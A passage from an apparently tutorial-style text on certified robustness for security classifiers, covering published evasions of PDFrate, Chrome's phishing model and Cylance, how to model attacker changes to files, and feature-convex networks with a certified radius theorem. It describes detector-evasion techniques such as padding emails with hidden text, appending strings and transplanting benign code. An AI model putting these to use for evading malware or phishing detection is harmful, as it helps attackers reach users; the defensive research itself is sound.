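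False alarms also limit how far a builder can harden a scanner. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports false-alarm rates for two well-known PDF detectors, 0.2 per cent for PDFrate and under 0.06 per cent for Hidost. When other researchers retrained malware detectors on altered samples to make them robust, the rate rose as high as 85 per cent for PDF files and 67 per cent for Android apps. Chen and colleagues kept their detector's rate to 0.56 per cent by training for narrowly defined guarantees, but that is still more than five times the 0.1 per cent limit.

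### PDFrate, Chrome and Cylance

Researchers have evaded several detectors that people were using. PDFrate was an online research service that scored PDF files with 1,000 decision trees. It searched a file's raw bytes for patterns and computed 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. For the 2014 paper *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov took 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, 97 of which scored 100 per cent. They inserted content that PDF viewers ignore but PDFrate counted. The median score fell to about 33 per cent, and they used a separate analysis tool to check that the altered files were still malicious.

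The attackers achieved this while controlling only a third of the features, half of which they could increase but not decrease, and without making any trial submissions to the service. Also knowing the training data and the type of classifier lowered the median only slightly further, to about 28 per cent, so keeping those details secret would have done little to protect PDFrate.

Šrndić and Laskov also tested a defence proposed by PDFrate's designers, which was to include samples of the expected attack in the training data. It worked when the defender had predicted the attack correctly, but accuracy fell below 10 per cent against a different attack.

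Google's Chrome browser used a simpler model to recognise phishing pages. Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, found in 2016 that it read the page's address, its structure and its words, and applied 2,130 weighted rules. It added up the weights of the matching rules to get a total $z$ and converted this to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^z}{1 + e^z}$$

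A page counted as suspicious if its score was at least 0.5, which means that $z$ was at least 0. One rule that indicated phishing had a weight of 2.52, and one that indicated a legitimate page had a weight of $-1.27$. Two fully matching rules with the second weight would therefore cancel one with the first.

Before blocking a suspicious page, Chrome had Google's servers check the address. A false alarm by the browser's model therefore caused little more than an extra check, while a miss meant that the servers never examined the page. Because false alarms do so little harm, the builder can set a low threshold and get larger certified radii.

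Google's phishing detector ran on the user's computer, where anyone could study it. Liang and colleagues completely recovered 85 per cent of its rules, even though Google had scrambled the names of the features. They disguised all 100 of the real phishing pages they tried by adding features typical of legitimate pages or removing suspicious ones.

Google later added a neural network that looks at a small screenshot of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues reported in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) that the older evasion still worked against the rule-based model. They also slightly altered the appearance of 135 phishing pages, and all of them got past the new network. These changes were not additive, because they altered existing pixels, and they had to leave the page looking like the site it imitated. Fairly light defences restored detection of most pages. Chrome regularly downloads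 new versions of its models, so neither study shows how well the current ones would do.

The case closest to the toy spam filter involves a commercial antivirus product from Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry. The product used a neural network to classify programs. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber got most known malware past it by appending strings of text, without rewriting the malware. In its summary in the AI Incident Database, Skylight claimed success with close to 90 per cent of 384 samples. Cylance measured a success rate of 50 per cent in its own tests, and BlackBerry (2019) said that the technique bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances.

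The strings came from a popular video game that the model was strongly biased towards. SC Media attributes this bias to Cylance having approved some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. If so, an attempt to prevent false alarms on the game made it possible to hide almost any malware from the detector.

Cylance responded within days. It added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough freedom to evade detection, and advised using other detection methods alongside machine learning.

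### Network traffic, fraud, hate speech and bots

Pfrommer and colleagues list several kinds of detector as reasons for one-sided certification, but they tested only one of them, malware detectors. Their other experiments used pictures of digits, clothes and animals. The other detectors on their list differ in how much freedom an attacker has.

A network intrusion detector reads the size, timing, destination and sometimes the content of traffic. An intruder can pad messages, delay them or add harmless connections, but the traffic must still follow the protocol and deliver the attack. The CERT Coordination Center nevertheless refers to some evidence that such detectors remain relatively easy to deceive. A busy network also produces so many connections that even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who check the alerts.

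Payment fraud detectors typically use the amount, time, place, device and account history. The fraudster chooses the amount and time but can't easily rewrite the history, and the payment must still send money where the fraudster wants it. An insurance claimant can reword the story but must still ask for money and stay consistent with whatever documents the insurer demands. The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how much it costs to have a person review each flagged payment or claim.

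Attackers have more ways to evade hate speech filters, because an abusive post only has to stay recognisable to its readers, who can understand words that are misspelled or broken up. According to Google, as quoted in Madhyamam's *Google creates spam detection using AI to make Gmail safer*, people use look-alike letters, invisible characters and added keywords to evade text classifiers like those that protect Gmail, YouTube and Google Play. A filter that treats every odd spelling as suspect will also remove jokes, dialect and quotations.

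Detectors of social media bots examine profiles, posting patterns and connections to other accounts. A bot's operator can rewrite its profile or post at hours more typical of people, but the account must still spread its message. False alarms lock real people out of their accounts.

### How much evasion happens outside the laboratory

There is plenty of evidence that people disguise harmful content, but less evidence that they target the learned part of a detector. The evidence is strongest for email. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the company has detected more than a million phishing emails that promised gift cards or other rewards from shops and were padded with hidden harmless text. Barracuda sells email security, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but its findings agree with what Cisco Talos saw a year earlier.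 Barracuda also says that generative AI makes the padding easy to vary, which weakens any defence that looks for repeated text.

Irrelevant text that the recipient can't see has little purpose except to influence software, but it is less clear which software the senders are targeting. eSecurity Planet's *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* describes the padding as an attempt to sway machine-learning and language-model detectors. The same text would also dilute the suspicious words for an older keyword filter, and the senders may not know which kind of detector they face.

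For malware, the evidence is mostly indirect. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, part of a widely used catalogue of real attackers' techniques, lists many groups that encrypt, compress or otherwise disguise their files. These methods also defeat signatures, which are fixed patterns from known malware, and slow human analysts, so their popularity doesn't show that anyone was targeting a learned model. The 6,315 files in the EMBER2024 challenge set evaded every product on VirusTotal for a time, but those products combine signatures, hand-written rules and machine learning, and some of the files may have passed because they were new.

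Researchers carried out the evasions in the PDFrate, Chrome and Cylance cases, so these cases are not evidence of how often criminals did the same. An attacker could have evaded these detectors with modest effort, and the Cylance method needed so little skill that criminals could have copied it.

The email counts also don't measure how often evasion succeeds. Barracuda's million messages are the ones it detected, and a company can't directly count the padded emails its filter passed as harmless. Users report some of these, but they are least likely to report the most convincing ones.

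## Choosing which changes to the input the certificate must cover

A certificate's usefulness depends on which changes it covers. If the set omits a change that attackers can easily make, they can evade the detector even though the proof is correct. Protecting against changes that no attacker could make usually causes more false alarms.

### Files and feature vectors

Attackers edit messages and files, but most certificates cover changes to the numbers that a feature extractor computes from them. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the space of messages and files the problem space and the space of these numbers the feature space. The extractor $E$ maps a file $z$ to its features $E(z)$. When the features are an image's pixels, anyone can turn altered features back into an image. A malware scanner's extractor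 usually can't be run backwards, because many files share the same features and some combinations of features belong to no working file.

A detector's measured accuracy can be much lower when an attack changes features freely than when it has to produce real files. In their 2019 work on PDF malware, Chen and colleagues attacked several detectors by changing the features freely, and average accuracy fell to 0.62 per cent. When they built real PDFs from the altered features, average accuracy was 94.25 per cent, because the changes had often broken the malware.

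A proof about features can still protect files. Suppose the attacker can apply any transformation $T$ from a list $M$. A set $S$ of feature vectors covers the attack on $z$ if

$$E(T(z)) \in S \quad \text{for every } T \text{ in } M.$$

If $S$ also contains vectors that no real file produces, the certificate is still valid but harder to obtain than necessary. Leaving out a vector that the attacker can reach is dangerous, because the certificate would not cover it.

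That mistake is easy to make, because added content can lower a feature, as invisible characters do when they break up a brand name. Gimenez and colleagues give an example from EMBER, a widely used feature set for Windows malware that includes a histogram of the bytes in a file's readable text. Suppose 20 of the 100 characters in that text are the letter "x", a share of 0.20. Adding 100 characters without an "x" lowers the share to 0.10. A certificate that covers only increases in features does not cover this change.

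Herzog and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an addition by its effect on the extractor's output. Their extractor reads a set of text strings from an Android app, and a permitted transformation has to satisfy

$$E(z) \subseteq E(T(z)),$$

which means that every string in the original set is still there after the change.

### What makes a change realistic

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on any attack that is meant to work on real files:

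- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker is able to make, for example adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered file still does its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so they define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- Plausibility means that the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes a person too.
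- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives any cleaning before the detector scores the file, such as the removal of code that never runs.

An earlier attack on Android detectors did badly on the last constraint because it added entries to the app's list of permissions, and a defender can find and discard permissions that the app never uses. Pierazzi and colleagues instead transplanted working code from harmless apps. In experiments on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded DREBIN, a well-known Android detector, and a hardened version of it. Each altered app took a few minutes on average to produce. Transplanted code also brings in features that the attacker didn't choose, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

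Although an attack has to meet all four constraints, a certificate can ignore some of them. Ignoring a constraint only enlarges the set of covered changes, so the guarantee stays sound. Builders usually ignore plausibility because nobody can write it as a formula. They must list the available transformations more carefully, because any change they leave out might evade the detector.

### Measuring one change in four ways

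An example scanner reads the first eight bytes of a file, divides each byte's value (0 to 255) by 255, and fills any empty places with 0. The file contains the five bytes 10, 200, 10, 200, 10. The table compares four small changes to the file by their $\ell_1$ norm, their edit distance (the fewest single-byte insertions, deletions and overwrites that produce the change), and the shortest contiguous block that contains every altered position.

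| Change | What the scanner reads | $\ell_1$ norm | Edit distance | Shortest block | Only adds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 200 10 200 10 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Overwrite the second byte with 10 | 10 10 10 200 10 0 0 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Insert a 10 at the front | 10 10 200 10 200 10 0 0 | 3.02 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| Delete the first byte | 200 10 200 10 0 0 0 0 | 3.02 | 1 | 5 | no |
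| Append 255 three times | 10 200 10 200 10 255 255 255 | 3.00 | 3 | 3 | yes |

Inserting one byte shifts every later byte one place to the right. Four positions change by 190 each and a fifth changes from 0 to 10, for a total of 770, or 3.02 after scaling.

The effect grows with the length of the file. Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method on malware stored as 512 by 512 grids of bytes. If the byte values in such a file alternated between 10 and 200, inserting one byte at the front would change the file by about 195,000 in $\ell_1$ norm, out of a possible 262,144. They point out that an $\ell_1$ radius of $r$ covers arbitrary changes to up to $r$ bytes, but they call this reading "primarily illustrative" because even reordering unrelated instructions can cause a large shift in the norm.

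An $\ell_\infty$ ball is an even worse fit for program files. A radius of 0.1 allows every byte to change by up to 25, which would break almost any program, but doesn't allow the attacker to change a single byte from 10 to 200.

Edit distance works well for an inserted byte, which counts as one edit, but appending a million bytes takes a million edits. A block set allows any change within one continuous stretch of limited length, so it suits overwritten or appended data. It covers an insertion only if the block can extend to the end of what the scanner reads. Builders can certify both kinds of set with smoothing or voting methods.

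A certificate that covers unlimited additions doesn't need to measure the size of a change, but it excludes every deletion and overwrite. Another option is to assign each change a weight and cover every combination of changes whose total weight stays within a limit. Edit distance is a special case in which every single-byte edit has the same weight, and unlimited addition is one in which additions have zero weight while deletions and overwrites have infinite weight.

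### The dispute over size

Gimenez and colleagues argue that guarantees limited to small changes are unrealistic for malware, because the size of a change is irrelevant. They contrast malware with spam that imitates a bank. The spammer can alter the bank's logo so that a detector no longer recognises it, but the change must be small enough that the recipient still takes the logo for the real one. Nobody looks at a program's bytes, so an attacker can add any amount of data to malware without making it less useful, as long as it still steals passwords or encrypts disks.

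Pfrommer and colleagues had argued for norm balls two years earlier. They noted that existing guarantees for spam and malware covered only attackers who add content, not those who could alter what was already there. A norm ball treats additions, removals and alterations alike, and a simple formula gives its radius for their convex models.

Both criticisms are sound. The byte example supports Gimenez and colleagues, because a norm ball can exclude a trivial edit while including changes that would destroy the program. Pfrommer and colleagues are right about the gap in addition-only guarantees, but a norm ball doesn't necessarily fill it, since deleting one byte can also move a file outside the ball. A norm ball is easiest to defend where the size of a change is a reasonable measure of its plausibility, as with logos and screenshots that have to fool a person.

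Recent malware research has mostly accepted the limits of addition-only sets. Herzog and colleagues state that removing or disguising content is feasible but treat it as out of scope. In their 2026 tests, five kinds of attack could each add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to an Android app, and none evaded their detector. This is strong evidence about additions, but it does not show what would happen if an attacker disguised the strings that the extractor reads.

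### Replacing distance with an order

Gimenez and colleagues define robustness without measuring distance. Let $M$ be the set of transformations available to the attacker. A program $P$ precedes a program $P'$, written $P \preceq_M P'$, if transformations from $M$ can turn $P$ into $P'$. A robust detector never goes from alarm to no alarm along this order:

$$\text{if } P \preceq_M P' \text{ and } f_\tau(E(P)) = 1, \text{ then } f_\tau(E(P')) = 1,$$

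for all programs $P$ and $P'$. This is a one-sided certificate in which everything reachable from $P$ takes the place of the ball.

In this order, any sequence of permitted transformations is itself permitted, whereas two steps can lead out of a norm ball even if each is shorter than its radius. The choice of $M$ therefore determines which changes the certificate must cover. If $M$ contained every possible addition and deletion, an attacker could strip any program down to nothing and build any other program in its place. Every program would then precede every other, and a robust detector would have to flag all of them or none. A useful $M$ therefore has to be limited, at least roughly, to transformations that keep malware working.

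$M$ can also include substitutions. In one of their examples, the attacker replaces a call to one Windows function with a call to an equivalent one, which lowers the first function's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1. A detector that uses the two counts separately might lower its score, but one that uses only their sum is unaffected. Choosing better features can therefore let the certificate cover a substitution, and Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one on suitable features.

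The choice of $M$ depends on the attacker. Off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program, but removing an imported function requires the source code, which a customer who rents malware may not have. A certificate that assumes imports never disappear would protect against a customer without the source code, but not against the malware's author. Gimenez and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the builder keeps the analysis of attackers' abilities up to date.

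### Counting branches in PDF files

A PDF file has the structure of a tree, with separate branches under the root for its pages, its metadata and the action to take when it opens. Chen and colleagues measured the difference between two PDFs by counting the top-level branches that differ, regardless of how much each one differs. Their feature set had 42 such branches.

The detector read 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular path through the tree exists. Changing the descriptive data affects at most 4 features, while changing the pages can affect 1,195. Both changes have a distance of 1, despite their very different $\ell_1$ sizes. This distance matches the attacker's effort better than $\ell_1$ size does, because pasting in pages from a harmless document is one operation however many pages there are.

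This set is enormous but easy to bound. Inserting content into the pages branch alone can produce up to $2^{1195}$ feature vectors, but all of them fit in a box where the affected features range from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. Chen and colleagues used bound propagation to compute the worst result in each box, then trained a neural network to reduce both worst-case and ordinary error. They applied the boxes only to malicious PDFs, so the guarantee is one-sided.

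The table gives the percentage of 3,416 malicious test files that each model provably still flags after any change of the stated kind. The monotone model consists of 100 small decision trees.

| Model | False alarms | Delete within 1 branch | Insert within 1 branch | Delete within 2 branches | Insert within all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% |
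| Monotone model | 1.78% | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% |
| Network trained for one-branch changes | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% |
| Same, plus insertions in all branches | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% |

The monotone model's results support the objection that Pfrommer and colleagues raised. The model withstands almost any insertion, but deleting content from a single branch can let more than nine in ten files evade it. Training against changes to one branch prevents most of these evasions and produces fewer false alarms than the monotone model. Training against insertions in every branch too more than triples the false-alarm rate.

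Chen and colleagues also ran attacks that went beyond the certified sets. Against the monotone model, they combined deletions with moving the exploit (the part that does the harm) to a different place in the file, and evaded the model on every file with at most ten feature changes per file. The network trained for one-branch changes also eventually failed on every file, but the easiest evasion by an attack designed for it took 263 feature changes. The network with the broadest training still caught 44 per cent of the malware after three weeks of attacks.

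Another attack started from a harmless PDF and inserted malicious content. None of the sets of changes covered this attack, because each certificate starts from a malicious file that the detector already flags. The network trained for one-branch changes caught none of the 250 files, and the network with the broadest training caught 50.8 per cent of them.

These results are from 2019, and the collection was easy to classify, as the ordinary network's 99.95 per cent accuracy shows. The percentages may not carry over to current malware, but the method of building the set of changes applies to any file format with a tree structure.

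### Pricing changes for tree ensembles

Under a norm, increasing a feature counts the same as decreasing it by the same amount, and all features usually count equally. But the difficulty of a change for an attacker varies widely with the feature and the direction. For instance, anyone can strip a digital signature from a program, but adding a genuine one from Microsoft is hard.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, replaced the norm ball with a box whose sides depend on these prices. An attacker can move feature $j$ anywhere in the range

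$$[x_j - l_j,\; x_j + h_j],$$

where $l_j$ and $h_j$ are larger for cheaper changes. The builder sorts each direction of each feature into one of four cost categories: negligible, low, medium or high.

One study chose the allowed changes for a detector of harmful links on Twitter, using 25 features and about 423,000 labelled tweets. One feature was the average number of internet addresses behind the final harmful page. Lowering it is cheap for spammers, but raising it means renting more servers from hosts that tolerate crime. One version of the limits let the attacker lower this feature by up to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 but not raise it, so a value of 0.50 had to stay within $[0.44, 0.50]$.

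The detector was an ensemble of decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data at thresholds such as "more than five addresses". For each proposed threshold, the training method finds the examples an attacker could push across it and assigns them to whichever side makes the split worse. It then chooses the split that does best with those assignments.

To evaluate the models, Chen and colleagues used an exact solver to find the lowest-cost successful evasion for each input they tested. In the table, negligible-cost changes count as 1 per unit, low-cost changes as 2 and medium-cost changes as 4, while high-cost changes are forbidden.

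| Training | Accuracy | False alarms | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball, radius 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball, radius 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost box with the fewest false alarms of the two shown | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |
| Cost box with the highest evasion cost under these prices | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |

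Evading the model trained with the best cost box was 10.6 times as expensive as evading the ordinarily trained model. Training with the larger $\ell_\infty$ ball made evasion even more expensive, but the resulting model falsely flagged about 12 per cent of harmless tweets. The cost boxes offer a better trade-off, although part of their advantage may come from the $\ell_\infty$ models' older training algorithm.

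For a single tweet, the solver's answer works like a certificate, because no evasion has a lower cost under the assumed costs. The average evasion cost does not guarantee a minimum for the next tweet. Larger boxes also didn't reliably produce stronger detectors. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the box that had given the highest average evasion cost by two thirds, the average fell from 0.106 to 0.064.

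### Guarantees for every possible input

The certificates for PDFs hold for particular test files. If next year's malware looks different, the share of files with a certificate may drop. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), Chen and colleagues therefore trained detectors to satisfy conditions that hold for every possible input.

Of the five conditions, monotonicity fixes the direction in which a feature can move the score. Stability limits how far the score can move when an attacker changes certain features arbitrarily, and the small-neighbourhood condition limits how far it can move when every feature changes a little.

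The other two conditions are one-sided because they apply only to inputs that the detector considers malicious with high confidence. Under the high-confidence condition, an input with a predicted probability of at least 0.98 must stay flagged after any change to a single easily manipulated feature. The redundancy condition puts easily manipulated features into groups, such as one containing total tweets and daily tweets, and requires the input to stay flagged after any changes confined to one group.

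The method builds the detector one decision tree at a time. After adding a tree, it uses an exact solver to search for a pair of inputs that violates a condition. If the solver finds one, the method retrains the detector with a new constraint that rules out that violation, then searches again. When no violating pair exists, the condition is proved and the method can add the next tree.

Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements on an underground forum to decide which features of a Twitter account were cheap to change. Accounts with names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for accounts listed with longer names. They therefore treated name length as cheap to change only from five characters upwards. Followers also cost money, so the researchers never let the detector's harm score rise when an account gained them. These prices are at least five years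 old, and anyone building a detector today would need new ones.

On 40,000 Twitter accounts, an ordinary tree ensemble caught 87.0 per cent of spam accounts, with a false alarm rate of 2.3 per cent. With all five conditions, the detector caught 81.6 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 2.4 per cent. For websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, four of the conditions together raised the false alarm rate from 0.3 to 3.2 per cent, but the detector caught every malicious site in the test. Training typically took 25 minutes for the website detector and 29 hours for the account detector, compared with about a minute for an ordinary model.

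If hardly any spam accounts reach a probability of 0.98, the high-confidence condition can easily hold for every input while protecting very few of them. A detector can also satisfy the condition by ignoring the features that attackers can easily change, as one of the comparison models for mining websites did. The builder should therefore report how many harmful test inputs reach the required confidence.

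### Matching the set to the detector

The following sets are reasonable starting points. The last column lists changes that need a separate defence or a larger set.

| Detector | Defensible set of changes | Main changes left out |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that reads words | any number of added words, plus a limited number of edits to existing ones | a completely rewritten message |
| Scanner that reads a program's raw bytes | a limited edit distance, plus appended blocks up to a stated length | encrypting or compressing the whole file |
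| Scanner that reads a list of permissions or functions | any additions, plus substitutions between equivalent functions | removing or disguising listed items |
| PDF scanner | insertions and deletions in a stated number of branches | malicious content placed in a harmless file |
| Phishing detector that reads logos or screenshots | a norm ball small enough that people still recognise the brand | a redesigned page that still convinces people |
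| Detector of spam accounts or payment fraud | a box based on current prices, or any change to the cheap features | stolen accounts with a genuine history |
| Network intrusion detector | extra padding, delays and connections, within the protocol's limits | a different attack method |

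## Certifying a radius for one class with feature-convex networks

When the set of changes is a norm ball, a certificate needs a lower bound on the score everywhere inside the ball. Pfrommer and colleagues use a convex score, so a single tangent at the harmful input gives this bound. The calculation takes milliseconds and the result is certain, but the detector can only learn benign regions of a restricted shape.

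### Convexity, subgradients and dual norms

A function $g$ is convex if a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph:

$$g(\theta a + (1-\theta) b) \le \theta g(a) + (1-\theta) g(b) \quad \text{for all } a, b \text{ and } 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

For example, $g(x) = x^2 - 1$ is convex. At $x = 2$, halfway between $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, its value is 3, which is less than the average of its values at the two ends, $(0 + 8)/2 = 4$.

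A tangent touches the graph at one point $x$ and stays on or below it everywhere else. Its slope $v$ is a subgradient of $g$ at $x$, which means that

$$g(y) \ge g(x) + v^\top (y - x) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Where $g$ is smooth, its only subgradient is the ordinary gradient $\nabla g(x)$, but at a kink it has several. *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Liu, Hu and Peng, 2026) gives the example $\max\{x, -2x\}$, where every slope from $-2$ to $1$ is a subgradient at $0$. Software that differentiates neural networks returns only one of them.

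Any subgradient gives a valid certificate, but some give a larger radius than others. For example, the score $\max\{x, 3x - 2\}$ equals 1 at $x = 1$, where its subgradients run from 1 to 3. The score reaches zero at $x = 0$, so the true distance is 1. The tangent with slope 1 gives a certified radius of 1, while the tangent with slope 3 gives only 0.33. Liu and colleagues recover the full set of subgradients to find the minimum of a convex network, and a builder could use the same set to pick the tangent with the largest radius.

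The other ingredient is a way to compute how far a change of a given size can lower the tangent. A change $\delta$ moves the tangent by $v^\top \delta$, and the dual norm of $v$ is the largest movement that a change of size 1 can produce:

$$\|v\|_{*} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} v^\top \delta.$$

Suppose $v = (1, 2)$ and the attacker has a budget of 1. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the attacker does best to change only the second feature, which moves the tangent by 2, the largest entry of $v$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker can change both features by 1 each, which moves the tangent by $1 + 2 = 3$, the sum of the entries. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the best direction is along $v$, which moves the tangent by $\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. So the dual of $\ell_1$ is $\ell_\infty$, the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. Reversing $\delta$ flips the sign of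 $v^\top \delta$, so $v^\top \delta$ is never below $-\|v\|_{*}\|\delta\|$.

### A network whose score is convex

Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced input-convex neural networks in 2017. The version that Pfrommer and colleagues use has layers of the form

$$z_l = \max\{0,\; W_l z_{l-1} + V_l x + b_l\},$$

where $x$ is the input, $z_l$ is the output of layer $l$, and $z_0 = x$. Taking the maximum with zero, separately for each entry, is called a ReLU. The last layer has the same form without the ReLU and produces a single number, the score $g$. From the second layer on, the matrices $W_l$ may not contain negative numbers. The first matrix, the biases $b_l$ and the "passthrough" matrices $V_l$, which feed the input directly into later layers, have no such restriction.

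The score is convex because every layer's output is convex. The inputs to the first layer's ReLUs are linear functions of the network's input, so they are convex whatever the signs of their weights. ReLU preserves convexity because it is convex and nondecreasing. The second layer adds these convex functions together with non-negative weights, then adds a linear term from the passthrough, which keeps the result convex. The same argument applies to each later layer. Even one negative weight on a ReLU output could break convexity, because $-\max\{0, x\}$ is not convex.

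Like monotone detectors, input-convex networks use non-negative weights, but their first layer can also have negative weights, so the score may fall when a feature rises. The detector can therefore learn that some features suggest an input is harmless, which a monotone detector can't.

Automatic differentiation can safely be used to compute the subgradient. When a ReLU's argument is exactly zero, the software assigns it a slope, usually 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues' description of the full set of subgradients implies that any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid subgradient of the whole network.

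Classifiers usually have one output per class and pick the largest. That would invalidate the certificate, because the decision would depend on the difference between two convex functions, which need not be convex. A developer who also wants to identify the type of malware can use the certified detector to separate harmful files from benign ones, then run an ordinary classifier on the files it flags.

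### Adding a feature map

A convex score forces the benign region to be convex (see the first section), which doesn't work for some data. Suppose harmful inputs lie between $-1$ and 1 on a line, with benign inputs on both sides. A convex score that is at most zero for the benign inputs is also at most zero everywhere between them, so the detector classifies every harmful input as benign.

Pfrommer and colleagues deal with this by applying a fixed transformation, the feature map $\varphi$, to the numbers that come out of the feature extractor. Theirs is

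$$\varphi(x) = (x - \mu,\; |x - \mu|),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over the data set, and the absolute value applies to each entry separately. With $\mu = 0$, the score $1 - |x|$ is linear in the second feature, hence convex in the features, and it is positive exactly when $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1. As a function of $x$ itself, it isn't convex. A feature-convex classifier is any classifier that applies a convex score to a feature map of this kind, provided the map has a finite Lipschitz constant.

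That constant, $\text{Lip}_p(\varphi)$, is the largest factor by which $\varphi$ can stretch a change measured in the $\ell_p$ norm. Suppose $\mu = 0.5$ and one input value drops by 0.1, from 0.3 to 0.2. The features move from $(-0.2, 0.2)$ to $(-0.3, 0.3)$. Each feature changes by 0.1, so the combined change is 0.2 in the $\ell_1$ norm, about 0.14 in $\ell_2$ and 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$. No change is stretched by a larger factor, because $|x - \mu|$ never changes by more than $x$ does. The constants are therefore at most 2 for $\ell_1$, $\sqrt{2}$ for $\ell_2$ and 1 for $\ell_\infty$.

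### The radius theorem

Let $x$ be an input that the detector flags, so that $g(\varphi(x)) > 0$, and let $\nabla g(\varphi(x))$ be a nonzero subgradient of $g$ at $\varphi(x)$. The theorem of Pfrommer and colleagues is that the detector still flags $x + \delta$ for every change $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_p < r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\text{Lip}_p(\varphi)\, \|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_{p,*}}.$$

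Here $\|\cdot\|_{p,*}$ is the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The formula is for $\tau = 0$; for any other threshold, $\tau$ is added to the score in the numerator.

To keep the proof short, write $s$ for the score $g(\varphi(x))$, $v$ for the subgradient, and $\Delta = \varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x)$ for the change in the features. The proof then takes one line for each ingredient:

$$\begin{aligned}
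g(\varphi(x) + \Delta) &\ge s + v^\top \Delta \\
&\ge s - \|v\|_{p,*}\, \|\Delta\|_p \\
&\ge s - \|v\|_{p,*}\, \text{Lip}_p(\varphi)\, \|\delta\|_p \\
&> 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the subgradient inequality, the second is the dual norm bound, and the third is the definition of the Lipschitz constant. The last line follows from the assumption that $\|\delta\|_p < r(x)$.

The formula is undefined when the subgradient is zero, but at a flagged input this can only happen if the detector flags everything and is therefore useless. Because the score is convex, a flat tangent at a flagged input means the score is positive everywhere.

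The radius grows with the detector's confidence and shrinks with the steepness of the score. It resembles the radius $(g(x) + \tau)/L$ from the first section, but $L$ had to bound the steepness of the score everywhere. Convexity removes the need for such a bound, because the slope at a single point limits how low the score can be everywhere else. The theorem therefore applies even to $x^2 - 1$, which gets steeper without limit and so has no finite $L$.

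### Two worked examples

The detector $g(x) = x^2 - 1$, with no feature map, flags every $x$ above 1 or below $-1$. At $x = 3$ the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is $8/6 \approx 1.33$. The nearest benign input is $x = 1$, at a distance of 2. The certified radius is smaller than this distance because the tangent has a constant slope of 6, while the curve flattens toward the boundary.

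At $x = 0$ the score is $-1$ and the verdict is "benign". The tangent is the flat line at $-1$, which is a lower bound on the score everywhere, but a certificate for a benign input needs an upper bound. The verdict is stable up to a distance of 1, but we can't prove this from the tangent. Applying the formula to a benign input can give a false guarantee. At $x = 0.5$ the score is $-0.75$ and the slope is 1, so the formula gives a radius of 0.75, but the detector raises an alarm just past $x = 1$, which is 0.5 away.

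The difficulty of exactly certifying the benign side depends on the norm. Without a feature map, a convex function reaches its maximum over an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ ball at one of the corners. For a file of 262,144 bytes, the $\ell_1$ ball has 524,288 corners, so checking them all would be slow but feasible. The $\ell_\infty$ ball has $2^{262144}$ corners, which is too many to check.

The second example has two features:

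$$g(x) = \max\{0, x_1\} + 2\max\{0, x_2\} - 1.$$

This is a small input-convex network with two ReLUs and non-negative output weights 1 and 2. At $(3, 2)$ the score is $3 + 4 - 1 = 6$ and the gradient is $(1, 2)$. In all three norms, the closest benign point is $(1, 0)$, reached by lowering both features by 2.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of $(1, 2)$ | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
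| $\ell_1$ | 2 | $6/2 = 3$ | 4 |
| $\ell_2$ | 2.24 | $6/2.24 = 2.68$ | 2.83 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 3 | $6/3 = 2$ | 2 |

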